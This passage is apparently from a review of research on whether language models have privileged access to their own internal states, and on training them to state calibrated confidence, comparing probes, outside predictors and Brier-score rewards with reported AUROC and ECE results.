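The result therefore depends on which outside observer the model is compared with. Someone with a copy of the model can run it ten times on the question and count how often it gives the same answer, and with enough effort can reproduce any internal state. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) defines introspection as a process that gives information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. On this definition, an observer who needs ten extra runs to match a single stated number doesn't rule out introspection. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the observer to the input and output texts. It defines a model as having strict privileged access to a quantity if the model's internal states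 encode the quantity and this observer can't reliably recover it.

A strong outsider can also judge a model's answers more accurately than the model does, even when the model has access to its own state. A doctor with an X-ray can judge better than the patient whether a bone is broken, although only the patient feels the pain. Losing to an outsider is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks access, particularly if the outsider knows more about the subject of the questions. A model can also beat an outsider without using such access, if its training contained more of its own track record than the outsider has seen.

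The intervention test has a different weakness, because a report can depend on an internal state indirectly. Song and colleagues describe an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can then correctly report a fever, and the report depends on the state of their body, but anyone else could have read the thermometer.

Song and colleagues found something similar in an experiment on language models. Earlier work had suggested that a model could introspect on its temperature setting (how randomly it picks tokens) by writing a sentence and then judging whether the setting was high or low. They repeated this with two GPT and two Gemini models, asking for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). The models nearly always judged their temperature to be high after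 a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, whatever it really was. They judged their own temperature no more accurately than that of another model whose sentence they read, and did no better than chance in either case.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets stricter conditions. The report must be accurate and must depend on the state, but not through text the model has already written. The model must also represent that it is in that state. Lindsey illustrates this last condition with an experimenter who stimulates a model's neurons so that it tends to say "love". When asked what it is thinking about, the model answers "I am thinking about love". The report is accurate and the stimulation caused it, but the model may not have represented that it was in that state before it produced the word. Similarly, an intervention that only made the token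 "95" more likely would raise a model's stated confidence without changing any assessment of its answer. The steering and swapping experiments on Gemma are less open to this objection because they altered activations before the request for a rating.

Lindsey tried to rule out such cases by asking a question that the injected state doesn't answer directly. He added the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time when he added it at the best layer and strength. He warns that the ability is unreliable and that injected patterns never occur in ordinary use. He did not identify the representation that his last condition requires, and he treats his evidence for it as indirect. Because the experiments tested injected concepts, they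 give no direct evidence about confidence in answers.

### Outside predictors that do as well

Xiao and colleagues ran a version of the outsider test on two open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B. Each model answered MMLU questions in free text, and another model graded the answers using the answer key. The researchers then trained each model to predict whether its own answers and the other model's answers were correct. One version of the predictor saw only the question, and the other also saw the answer. The researchers trained on nearly 10,000 questions and tested on about 3,500.

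| Model that answered | Predictor | AUROC from question alone | AUROC from question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Itself | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama 3 70B | Itself | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |

When the predictor sees only the question, the average AUROC is 0.755 when a model predicts its own correctness and 0.743 when the other model predicts it. With about 3,500 questions, chance could produce a difference of that size. When the predictor also sees the answer, Qwen predicts Llama's correctness much better than Llama does. Qwen answered 83.5% of the MMLU questions correctly and Llama 78.3%, so Qwen more often knows the right answer and can check Llama's answer against it. This doesn't require access to either model's internal state, so the version without answers is the fairer test.

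Xiao and colleagues also report that the two models predicted Llama's correctness from the question alone with accuracies of 77.6% and 78.2%. We can learn little from these accuracies, because a predictor that always expected Llama to be right would have scored about 78%.

Training might have taught the models to rely on the record of past answers and ignore a signal they already had, so the researchers also used P(True) to compare five smaller models without that training. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for all five models, including itself. The other four models all judged Mistral 7B's answers better (AUROC 0.736 to 0.844) than Mistral did (0.633). All five predictors did best on Mistral's answers, so those answers were the easiest to judge, and the fact that Mistral did better on its own answers than on the other models' is not evidence that it had access to its own state.

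An outside predictor can do better with records from several models. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models, including Llama 3 70B. On Llama's answers, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.849 and an ECE of 0.025, compared with 0.584 and 0.200 for Llama's own P(True). On Phi-3-mini, whose answers were not in its training data, its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record.

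The outside predictor trained on MMLU ranked trivia answers as well as one trained on trivia (0.896 against 0.895). Its calibration did not carry over, but a few labels restored it. These results weaken another proposed test for access. Binder and colleagues argue that if a model learns to predict whether its answers are correct on one set of questions and stays calibrated on very different ones, it is probably introspecting, because links between a question's features and its difficulty are unlikely to carry over.

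Seo and colleagues try to separate a model's awareness of itself from the information in the question. They estimate how well a predictor would do with question information alone and subtract this from its full performance. If Model C's halves are two subjects, the difference is 0.875 − 0.875 = 0. If the subjects are evenly mixed and a reader of the question could do no better than chance, the difference is 0.875 − 0.5 = 0.375. Seo and colleagues conclude that existing methods for predicting false answers rely heavily on question information and do badly on new kinds of question.

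The subtraction attributes everything the two sources share to the question. A model might detect that it can't recall a tax rule and so state 24%, while an outsider reaches the same number from the subject. The remainder would be 0 even though the model had read its own state. The same overlap affects the comparison by Xiao and colleagues, so an outsider's equal score doesn't settle whether a model has access to its own state. Any such access does, however, add little to the outsider's prediction on those questions.

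### Questions on which the models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues designed an experiment to deal with this overlap. They graded the answers of three open models of similar size, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. They then trained probes to predict whether a given model, such as Llama, would be right. Some probes used Llama's activations, and others used Qwen's or Gemma's activations on the same question. All the activations came from the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. If Llama has private information about whether it will succeed, the probe on its own activations should do best.

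On the full test sets, probes on other models predicted a model's success as well as its own probe did for two of the three models on factual questions, and for all three in mathematics. One reason may be that the models tend to succeed and fail together. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. A sign in Gemma's activations that Gemma will succeed therefore usually predicts Llama's success too, so Gemma's private information can substitute for Llama's.

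Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions where one of the two models was right and the other wrong. The table shows the AUROC of the probe on a model's own activations minus the AUROC of the best probe on another model's activations. The factual columns average the three sets. The figures come from a version of the analysis that added a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

| Model predicted | Factual, all questions | Factual, models disagree | MATH problems, models disagree |
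|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.019 | +0.027 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.003 | +0.023 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.010 | +0.012 | −0.009 |

With the three original models, the advantage on factual questions was statistically significant in all nine combinations of model and question set. Ashuach and colleagues put it at about 5%, meaning that the model's own probe closes about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe's AUROC and a perfect 1. In AUROC, the advantage is about 0.02. Their percentages imply that the outside probes scored close to 0.5 on these questions, so the models' own probes were only slightly better than chance.

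The advantage was absent in the early layers, appeared between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the model, and grew towards the end. Ashuach and colleagues take this as a sign that the advantage comes from each model retrieving facts from its own memory. They suggest that the difficulty of a mathematics problem lies in its structure, which is available to any model. Much of the signal on factual questions also came from the topic. When they replaced each question with a sentence that only listed its names and nouns, probes kept between 54% and 75% of their above-chance performance on the three factual datasets.

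It is harder to say how much private information the advantage represents. Ashuach and colleagues considered whether these questions are just harder, and replied that extra difficulty should hurt all the probes equally. But the questions were also selected so that the other model's result is always the opposite of the target's. When Llama is the target, any signs that Gemma will succeed therefore predict that Llama will fail. If a probe on Gemma's activations has learned to use those signs, the probe on Llama's activations can do better merely because they don't mislead it. The gap is still good evidence that activations hold information specific to one model, since probes that all use the same public features would be wrong together, but it may overstate how much the target model's activations reveal about its own success.

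A user also can't use the advantage directly, because selecting these questions requires correctness labels for both models. On a normal mix of questions, the advantage was close to zero for every model except Gemma.

Most importantly, the experiment tested only activations, and none of the models stated a confidence. A probe with access to labels can find information in the activations that doesn't affect the confidence a model states. Miao and Ungar found separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence, which suggests that this may happen often. A stated confidence could also reflect information the probes missed, because they read the question before there was an answer, and a confidence stated afterwards could draw on a state that forms later, like the one in Gemma.

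### A model's judgements against its own probabilities

Correctness is hard to use in tests of introspection because it depends on the world as well as the model. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) instead used the probability a model gives to a piece of text, which the model's own state fixes completely. For pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here", they computed how much more probable one sentence was than the other under the model. They also asked the model which was the better English sentence and measured how strongly it favoured one reply. If the model introspects, its judgements should follow its own probabilities more closely than another model's.

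This test is fair only if the other model is very similar. Song and colleagues compared 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters, including versions of the same model trained from different random starting points. They kept the 294 sentence pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. The correlation between judgements and probabilities never rose above 0.25, even within one model. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no more closely than they matched the probabilities of a version with a different starting point, an instruction-tuned version or another model from the same family. Only the probabilities of unrelated models matched significantly less closely, and the difference was just 0.03.

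In a second experiment, models judged which of two words better continues a text. The experiment used four sets of 1,000 items, including nonsense sentences and random words that have no right continuation, so that models couldn't agree just because they all knew the answer. Again there was no sign that a model had special access to its own probabilities.

Song and colleagues also used a regression to test for an extra effect when a model is paired with itself, controlling for the similarity between models. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because even perfect introspection would produce no extra effect. If a model's judgements matched its own probabilities perfectly, their correlation with another model's probabilities would equal the similarity between the two models. Their correlation with its own probabilities would be 1, which is also the model's similarity to itself. The low correlations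 are stronger evidence, because a model that read its own probabilities well would have shown much higher ones.

The result is relevant to stated confidence because it concerns prompted reports by models without special training. Song and colleagues acknowledge that training might still give models access to their own state, and that larger closed models might already have it.

### Models that predict their own behaviour

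Binder and colleagues found the opposite when they trained models to report on themselves. They put a prompt inside a hypothetical question, asking, for example, what the second character of the model's answer would be, or whether it would choose the option that brings more wealth. The model had to reply without writing out its reasoning, and the researchers compared the reply with its behaviour when given the prompt directly. Models without this training did about as well as always guessing the most common behaviour. Training on 30,000 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of task from 32.6% to 49.4%.

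They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. In the other direction, GPT-4o predicted itself 49.4% of the time and Llama predicted it 36.6%. Because each model predicted itself better than the other model did, a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More training data didn't close the gap either, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

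In this experiment, calibration counts as evidence that a model has access to its own state because the researchers compared the model's calibration with that of another model trained on its behaviour. If a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, a calibrated prediction of the second character gives "a" 70% and "e" 30%. The training examples contained only the model's most likely behaviour, not how often it would do something else. Yet in a test with sequences of animals, the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual frequencies fell from 23.0 percentage points to 8.7 after training. The gap was 21.3 points for the other model, which was trained on Llama's behaviour.

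Binder and colleagues also ran a form of the intervention test. After GPT-4o had learned to predict itself, they trained it further on 1,000 examples of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behaviour, none of which included hypothetical questions. On other prompts where this changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. If it had been predicting from a fixed table of its earlier habits, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

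Models' advantage in predicting themselves was limited to short, simple outputs. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. Llama was right 74.5% of the time about whether it would give way to a user's hint or challenge, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

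In their grammar study, Song and colleagues object that Binder's team fine-tuned the models and didn't control for how similar they were. GPT-4o differs from Llama in training data and design, so a close relative might have predicted Llama's behavior nearly as well as Llama did. That comparison would be useful, but a close relative could succeed by using its own nearly identical state, which would hide real access just as agreement did in the experiment by Ashuach and colleagues.

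Both results can be right, because Song and colleagues tested models on probabilities without training them for the task, while Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour. Binder and colleagues suggest that their models simulate themselves, working out internally what they would write and then reporting the property they were asked about. This would explain why the models fail on long outputs, which they can't work out in a single step.

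Self-simulation might help with confidence, since a model could use it to estimate how consistently it would give an answer. Binder and colleagues note that estimating whether the answer is true is different, because the model has no direct access to the truth. They cite one earlier comparison, in which Kadavath and colleagues had models predict their own and each other's knowledge, and describe its results as mixed but generally positive.

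## What changes when a model is trained to state calibrated confidence?

Training a model to state calibrated confidence usually improves both calibration and discrimination on questions like those in the training data. On new subjects the gains are smaller, and sometimes either calibration or discrimination gets worse. Unlike recalibration, training can also change how a model ranks its answers, so it could in principle improve Model A as well as Model B. The result depends heavily on the target, which is the number the developer wants the model to state for each answer.

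### Accuracy as the target

In an early study, *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans trained a model to state confidence that matched its accuracy on each subtask. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) point out in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* that every question in a subtask therefore had the same label. If Model C's strong half is all geography and its weak half all tax law, every geography question is labeled 96% and every tax question 24%, as in the earlier table of subjects, so the labels can't separate right tax answers from wrong ones.

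Steyvers and colleagues set a target for each question separately. They asked GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B every question ten times and counted how often the commonest answer came up. They then worked out how often the model was right at that level of agreement and used this accuracy, plus a little random noise, as the target. On MMLU-Pro, for example, eight matching answers out of ten might mean an accuracy of only 35%. Finally, they fine-tuned each model (trained it further on examples) on its own commonest answers with these numbers attached. These are the results for GPT-4.1 mini after training on the first three sets together:

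| Test questions | In training? | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Yes | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| GSM8K | Yes | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| TriviaQA | Yes | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| TruthfulQA | No | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | No | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| LegalBench (law) | No | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

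Accuracy barely changed, so the higher AUROCs are not a side effect of the model getting more answers right. The very high ECEs before training are partly due to how the test questions were chosen. In the first three sets, Steyvers and colleagues removed many of the questions that the model answered the same way all ten times, which left a harder mixture than usual for both training and testing. This may also be why ECE got worse on TruthfulQA, which they used in full. A model trained on a hard mixture learns to state low confidence, which may have been too low for TruthfulQA.

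GPT-4.1 mini learned to rank its answers from the agreement among its samples, but it learned the right level of confidence from the conversion of that agreement to accuracy. When Steyvers and colleagues trained it to state raw agreement, AUROC was about the same as with the conversion, but ECE was 0.27 higher on average. The conversion matters because models often give the same wrong answer repeatedly.

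The researchers also tested whether the training carried over to another way of reporting confidence, in which the model sees two questions and chooses the one it is more likely to get right. Training on numerical confidence did not improve these choices, and training on choices did not improve the numbers. Training on both tasks gave better numbers on new subjects than training on numbers alone. For example, AUROC on MetaMedQA was 0.79 instead of 0.75, and ECE on LegalBench was 0.15 instead of 0.20. For Llama, however, joint training made the choices slightly worse than training on choices alone. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learn rating and comparing as separate routines.

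### A reward that includes the Brier score

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out replies and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the model gains nothing by stating its confidence accurately. Damani and colleagues subtracted the squared error of the stated confidence:

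reward = z − (c − z)²

Here z is the correctness label and c is the stated confidence. Averaged over many answers, the reward is the accuracy minus the Brier score. This average is 0.36 for Model A, 0.27 for Model B and 0.49 for Model C. The usual reward would be 0.60 for all three. Because the Brier score is strictly proper, a model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right.

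Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used the same reward in a different form, 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy stayed near 35%. Always stating a confidence equal to the model's accuracy would give a Brier score of 0.230, so the trained model's confidence must also discriminate between right and wrong answers.

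The gain is less reliable on new subjects. Xi and colleagues cite Damani's team's results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. On TriviaQA, which was new to the model, its ECE was 0.06 and its AUROC was 0.73. On the much harder SimpleQA, where it answered 12% of questions correctly, its ECE was 0.34 and its AUROC was 0.60.

Wang and colleagues reran the method on Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, using only mathematics for training. They tested it on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions, most of them factual. They also tried a supervised stage of their own, CalibSFT, in which the model learns from prepared examples before reinforcement learning begins. These are the averages:

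| Training | Mathematics: AUROC | Mathematics: ECE | Other: AUROC | Other: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.732 | 0.315 | 0.642 | 0.515 |
| Reward with the Brier score | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| Supervised stage only | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| Supervised stage, then reward with the Brier score | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |

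The Brier reward improved calibration and discrimination on both groups of questions, but much less outside mathematics. On the non-mathematical questions, the trained model had an accuracy of 44% and a Brier score of 0.311. It would have scored below 0.25 by always stating a confidence equal to its accuracy on each set, so its remaining overconfidence outweighed the benefit of its discrimination.

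### Why the reward may leave the numbers unchanged

A model in reinforcement learning learns only from the replies it tries, and untrained models seldom state low confidence. Wang and colleagues show that training changes the model's preference for a confidence value in proportion to

π × (u − ū),

where π is how often the model states the value, u is the expected reward for stating it, and ū is the model's average reward. Take Model B's weak half, where 24% of answers are right. The squared-error part of the reward averages −0.618 for a stated 90% and −0.182 for a stated 24%. If the model states 90% in 99 tries out of 100 and 24% in the other one, the push towards 24% is 0.01 × (−0.182 + 0.614) = 0.004. If it stated each value half of the time, the push would be 0.109, about 25 times as strong.

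Xi and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried a similar reward on Qwen3-14B. In their longest run, which lasted 437 training steps, average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while accuracy moved between 0.69 and 0.81. They had tuned the method only lightly, so this doesn't show that the reward can't work on this model.

In the run by Wang and colleagues, ECE fell during training but AUROC did not rise. They conclude that the model's confidence only moved between a few high values, without the model learning to separate right answers from wrong ones. In their test results, however, AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.719 to 0.824, and they don't explain the discrepancy. Their evidence on difficulty is clearer. After training with the Brier reward, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence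 was only 9.7% lower.

CalibSFT is meant to make the model state a wider range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning begins. Wang and colleagues sample 50 replies to each question and set each reply's target halfway between the question's success rate and 100% if the reply is right, or 0% if it is wrong. If 12 of the 50 replies are right, the right ones get a target of 62% and the wrong ones 12%. The average target is 24%, the same as the success rate, which they prove is the best single confidence for the question. They then draw the same number of replies for each target value, because 61% of the targets would otherwise be exactly 0% or 100%. The model learns the confidence from all the replies but the reasoning only from the right ones.

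On its own, CalibSFT made the model better calibrated on non-mathematical questions but worse at ranking its answers. Reinforcement learning then improved the ranking beyond its original level. Starting from CalibSFT improved calibration and ranking on both mathematical and non-mathematical questions for all five reinforcement-learning methods that Wang and colleagues tried.

### What a probe reads just before the answer

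Xi and colleagues took their targets from the model's activations. They studied two open reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. Their probe reads the activations at the last token before the answer, after the reasoning. They trained it on graded replies to 10,000 TriviaQA questions and tested it on 1,000 questions from each of four factual datasets, with ten replies per question.

The probe beat the stated confidence in all 24 comparisons of ECE, AUROC and Brier score, and its ECE was between 5 and 38 times lower. These are the results for Qwen, with Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score:

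| Questions (accuracy) | Source | ECE | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (73%) | Stated | 0.178 | 0.052 | 0.059 | 0.194 | 0.184 |
| | Probe | 0.015 | 0.001 | 0.116 | 0.197 | 0.081 |
| EntityQuestions (27%) | Stated | 0.529 | 0.297 | 0.040 | 0.207 | 0.455 |
| | Probe | 0.014 | 0.000 | 0.098 | 0.196 | 0.097 |
| NQ-open (44%) | Stated | 0.436 | 0.207 | 0.023 | 0.249 | 0.416 |
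| | Probe | 0.078 | 0.009 | 0.077 | 0.246 | 0.177 |
| SimpleQA (7%) | Stated | 0.661 | 0.480 | 0.001 | 0.067 | 0.532 |
| | Probe | 0.075 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.061 | 0.076 |

The stated and probe rows have slightly different uncertainty because some replies contained no readable number. The components add up only approximately because Xi and colleagues computed them with ten bins.

On the first three sets, the probe nearly removed the calibration error and raised the resolution, which almost doubled on TriviaQA and more than doubled on the other two. On SimpleQA, the probe had almost no resolution, and its Brier score of 0.076 was worse than the 0.061 it would have gotten by giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy.

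The probe has an advantage in the ECE comparison because it was trained on correctness labels and the stated confidence was not. Recalibrating the stated confidence removes this advantage on TriviaQA but not on the other three sets, where the recalibrated confidence still had an ECE of 0.274, compared with about 0.06 for the probe. The activations therefore contain information that the stated confidence lacks.

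Most of that information is about the question rather than the individual reply. The probe's ordinary AUROC on TriviaQA was above 0.9 for both Qwen and Ministral, but among replies to the same question its AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral. For Qwen, counting how often each answer came up did about as well (0.637). When Xi and colleagues sampled 32 replies to each TriviaQA question and picked the one with the highest probe score, Qwen was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 77.1% for a majority vote. At least one of the 32 replies was right for 87.9% of the questions, so a score that reliably separated right answers from wrong ones could have done much better.

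### Training on the probe's scores

A user who sees only a model's text can't run a probe, so Xi and colleagues trained the model to state the probe's scores. They sampled 20 replies to each TriviaQA training question and replaced the confidence in each reply with the probe's score, both in the reasoning and at the end. In one reply, the model had named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85%, when the right answer was Glasgow. They kept York as the answer in the training example but changed the confidence to the probe's score of 66%.

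A second model then checked that the wording of the reasoning suited the new number, and Xi and colleagues kept at most one reply per question. They fine-tuned the base version of the model, the one before instruction and reasoning training, on 10,000 of these replies. For comparison, they gave the same procedure other targets. They also ran ConfTuner, an existing method that trains the final number on each answer's correctness label with a form of the Brier score. These are the results for Qwen, with averages over the three sets that played no part in training:

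| Target | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC | New sets: ECE | New sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Accuracy over the question's 20 replies | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Share of replies with the same answer | 0.063 | 0.876 | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| Probe's score for the reply | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Average probe score for the question | 0.012 | 0.930 | 0.099 | 0.785 |
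| Correctness label (ConfTuner) | 0.048 | 0.913 | 0.125 | 0.815 |

Fine-tuning with unchanged confidence numbers as targets left ECE on the new sets at 0.522, so the improvement comes from the choice of targets. With the probe's scores as targets, the average Brier score on the new sets was 0.147. Always stating the model's accuracy on each set would have scored worse, at about 0.175. On SimpleQA, however, the trained model scored 0.105, worse than the 0.070 that a constant would have scored.

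ConfTuner ranked answers best on the new sets, though Xi and colleagues ran it only once. However, the confidence it stated was sometimes inconsistent within a reply. Among replies that also mentioned a confidence in the reasoning, the final number differed from it by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% after training on the probe's scores.

Training Qwen on the probe's scores worked better than training it on its measured accuracy, even though the scores were less accurate estimates of its true accuracy on each question. With ten replies per question, the typical error was 0.077 for the measured accuracy and 0.187 for the average probe score. To find out why the probe's scores worked better, Xi and colleagues made hybrid targets that combined the ranking from one source with the spread of values from the other. The probe's ranking with the measured accuracies' values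 lowered ECE on the new sets to 0.145. The opposite combination left it at 0.233, about the same as measured accuracy alone.

Nearly all of the benefit from the probe's ranking came from questions that the model almost never got right, which made up 56% of the new sets. On these questions, the model trained on measured accuracy stated 29% confidence on average, and the one trained with the probe's ranking stated 18%. Xi and colleagues suggest that the model can learn the probe's ranking because the ranking comes from its own activations. They suggest that measured accuracy also varies for reasons that the activations don't reflect, and that the model can only memorise those variations question by question. Models reproduced probe-ranked training targets more closely, but Xi and colleagues regard this as consistent with their explanation, not as proof of it. They tested the explanation only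 on Qwen.

The method also worked on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, Qwen's ECE fell from 0.085 to 0.023 and its AUROC rose from 0.729 to 0.854. But the trained model was still overconfident when Qwen chose the same wrong answer whatever order the options were in. On those questions it stated 69% confidence on average, compared with 89% for the original model and 67% for the probe.

### An open channel or a table of difficulty?

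These results could mean that the model already had an internal signal of whether it knew the answer, and that training connected its stated confidence to that signal. They could instead mean that training taught the model which questions are hard, which an outside observer could also learn.

Guo and colleagues favour the first reading. Before training, the activations at the token where the model writes its confidence pointed to a high number for right and wrong answers alike. After training, the activations for wrong answers pointed to low numbers, while the model's representations elsewhere had changed little. They take this to mean that training sharpened an existing structure. But a model that recognised hard questions from their wording would also have that information in its activations before training, and the same small change could connect it to the stated number.

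A test on mathematics gives better evidence that the model did not just learn a table of confidence by topic. Xi and colleagues gave 500 competition-style problems to the Qwen model trained only on trivia. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.718 for a model fine-tuned the same way but without the probe's scores. A table learned from trivia would have no entry for algebra, so the model must have learned something more general, which may be a signal of its own success or a broad sense of what makes a question hard.

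Other results suggest that the model learned mainly about questions rather than individual replies. Training on the average probe score for each question, which is the same whether the reply is right or wrong, worked slightly better than training on a separate score for each reply. After training, picking the most confident of 16 replies gave an accuracy of 77.8% on TriviaQA, slightly below the 78.6% from a majority vote. The trained model's confidences in conflicting answers to the same question added up to 138% on average, which was lower than the original model's 229% but still above the 100% limit for a coherent set.

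These results don't establish that the model relies on a table of difficulty, however, because it could instead be using an internal signal of whether it can recall the answer. That signal would be the same for every answer to a given question, so even a model that read it perfectly would have a within-question AUROC of 0.5. The failure to transfer in the study by Steyvers and colleagues doesn't distinguish the two explanations either, because both an internal signal and a table of difficulty should help a model choose between two questions as well as rate one.

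A researcher could tell the two readings apart by changing what the model knows after confidence training ends. Suppose Model C has learned to state 96% for geography and 24% for tax law. The researcher then teaches it the right answers to some tax questions it used to get wrong, using examples that contain no confidence numbers. If the stated confidence follows an internal signal, it should rise on those questions and stay near 24% on similar tax questions the model was not taught. If it comes from a table, it should stay near 24% on both sets of questions.

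The researcher should also teach the model false answers to another group of tax questions. A model with access to its own state would become more confident in these answers too, while one using a table would again state 24%.

Xi and colleagues could also add scores from a predictor that sees only the question's text to the training targets they compare. A model should find these scores easy to learn, because they depend only on the question. If training on them worked as well as training on the probe's scores, the benefit would not depend on the model's own activations. Better results from the probe's scores, particularly on questions where similar models disagree, would be evidence of a channel between the model's activations and its stated confidence.
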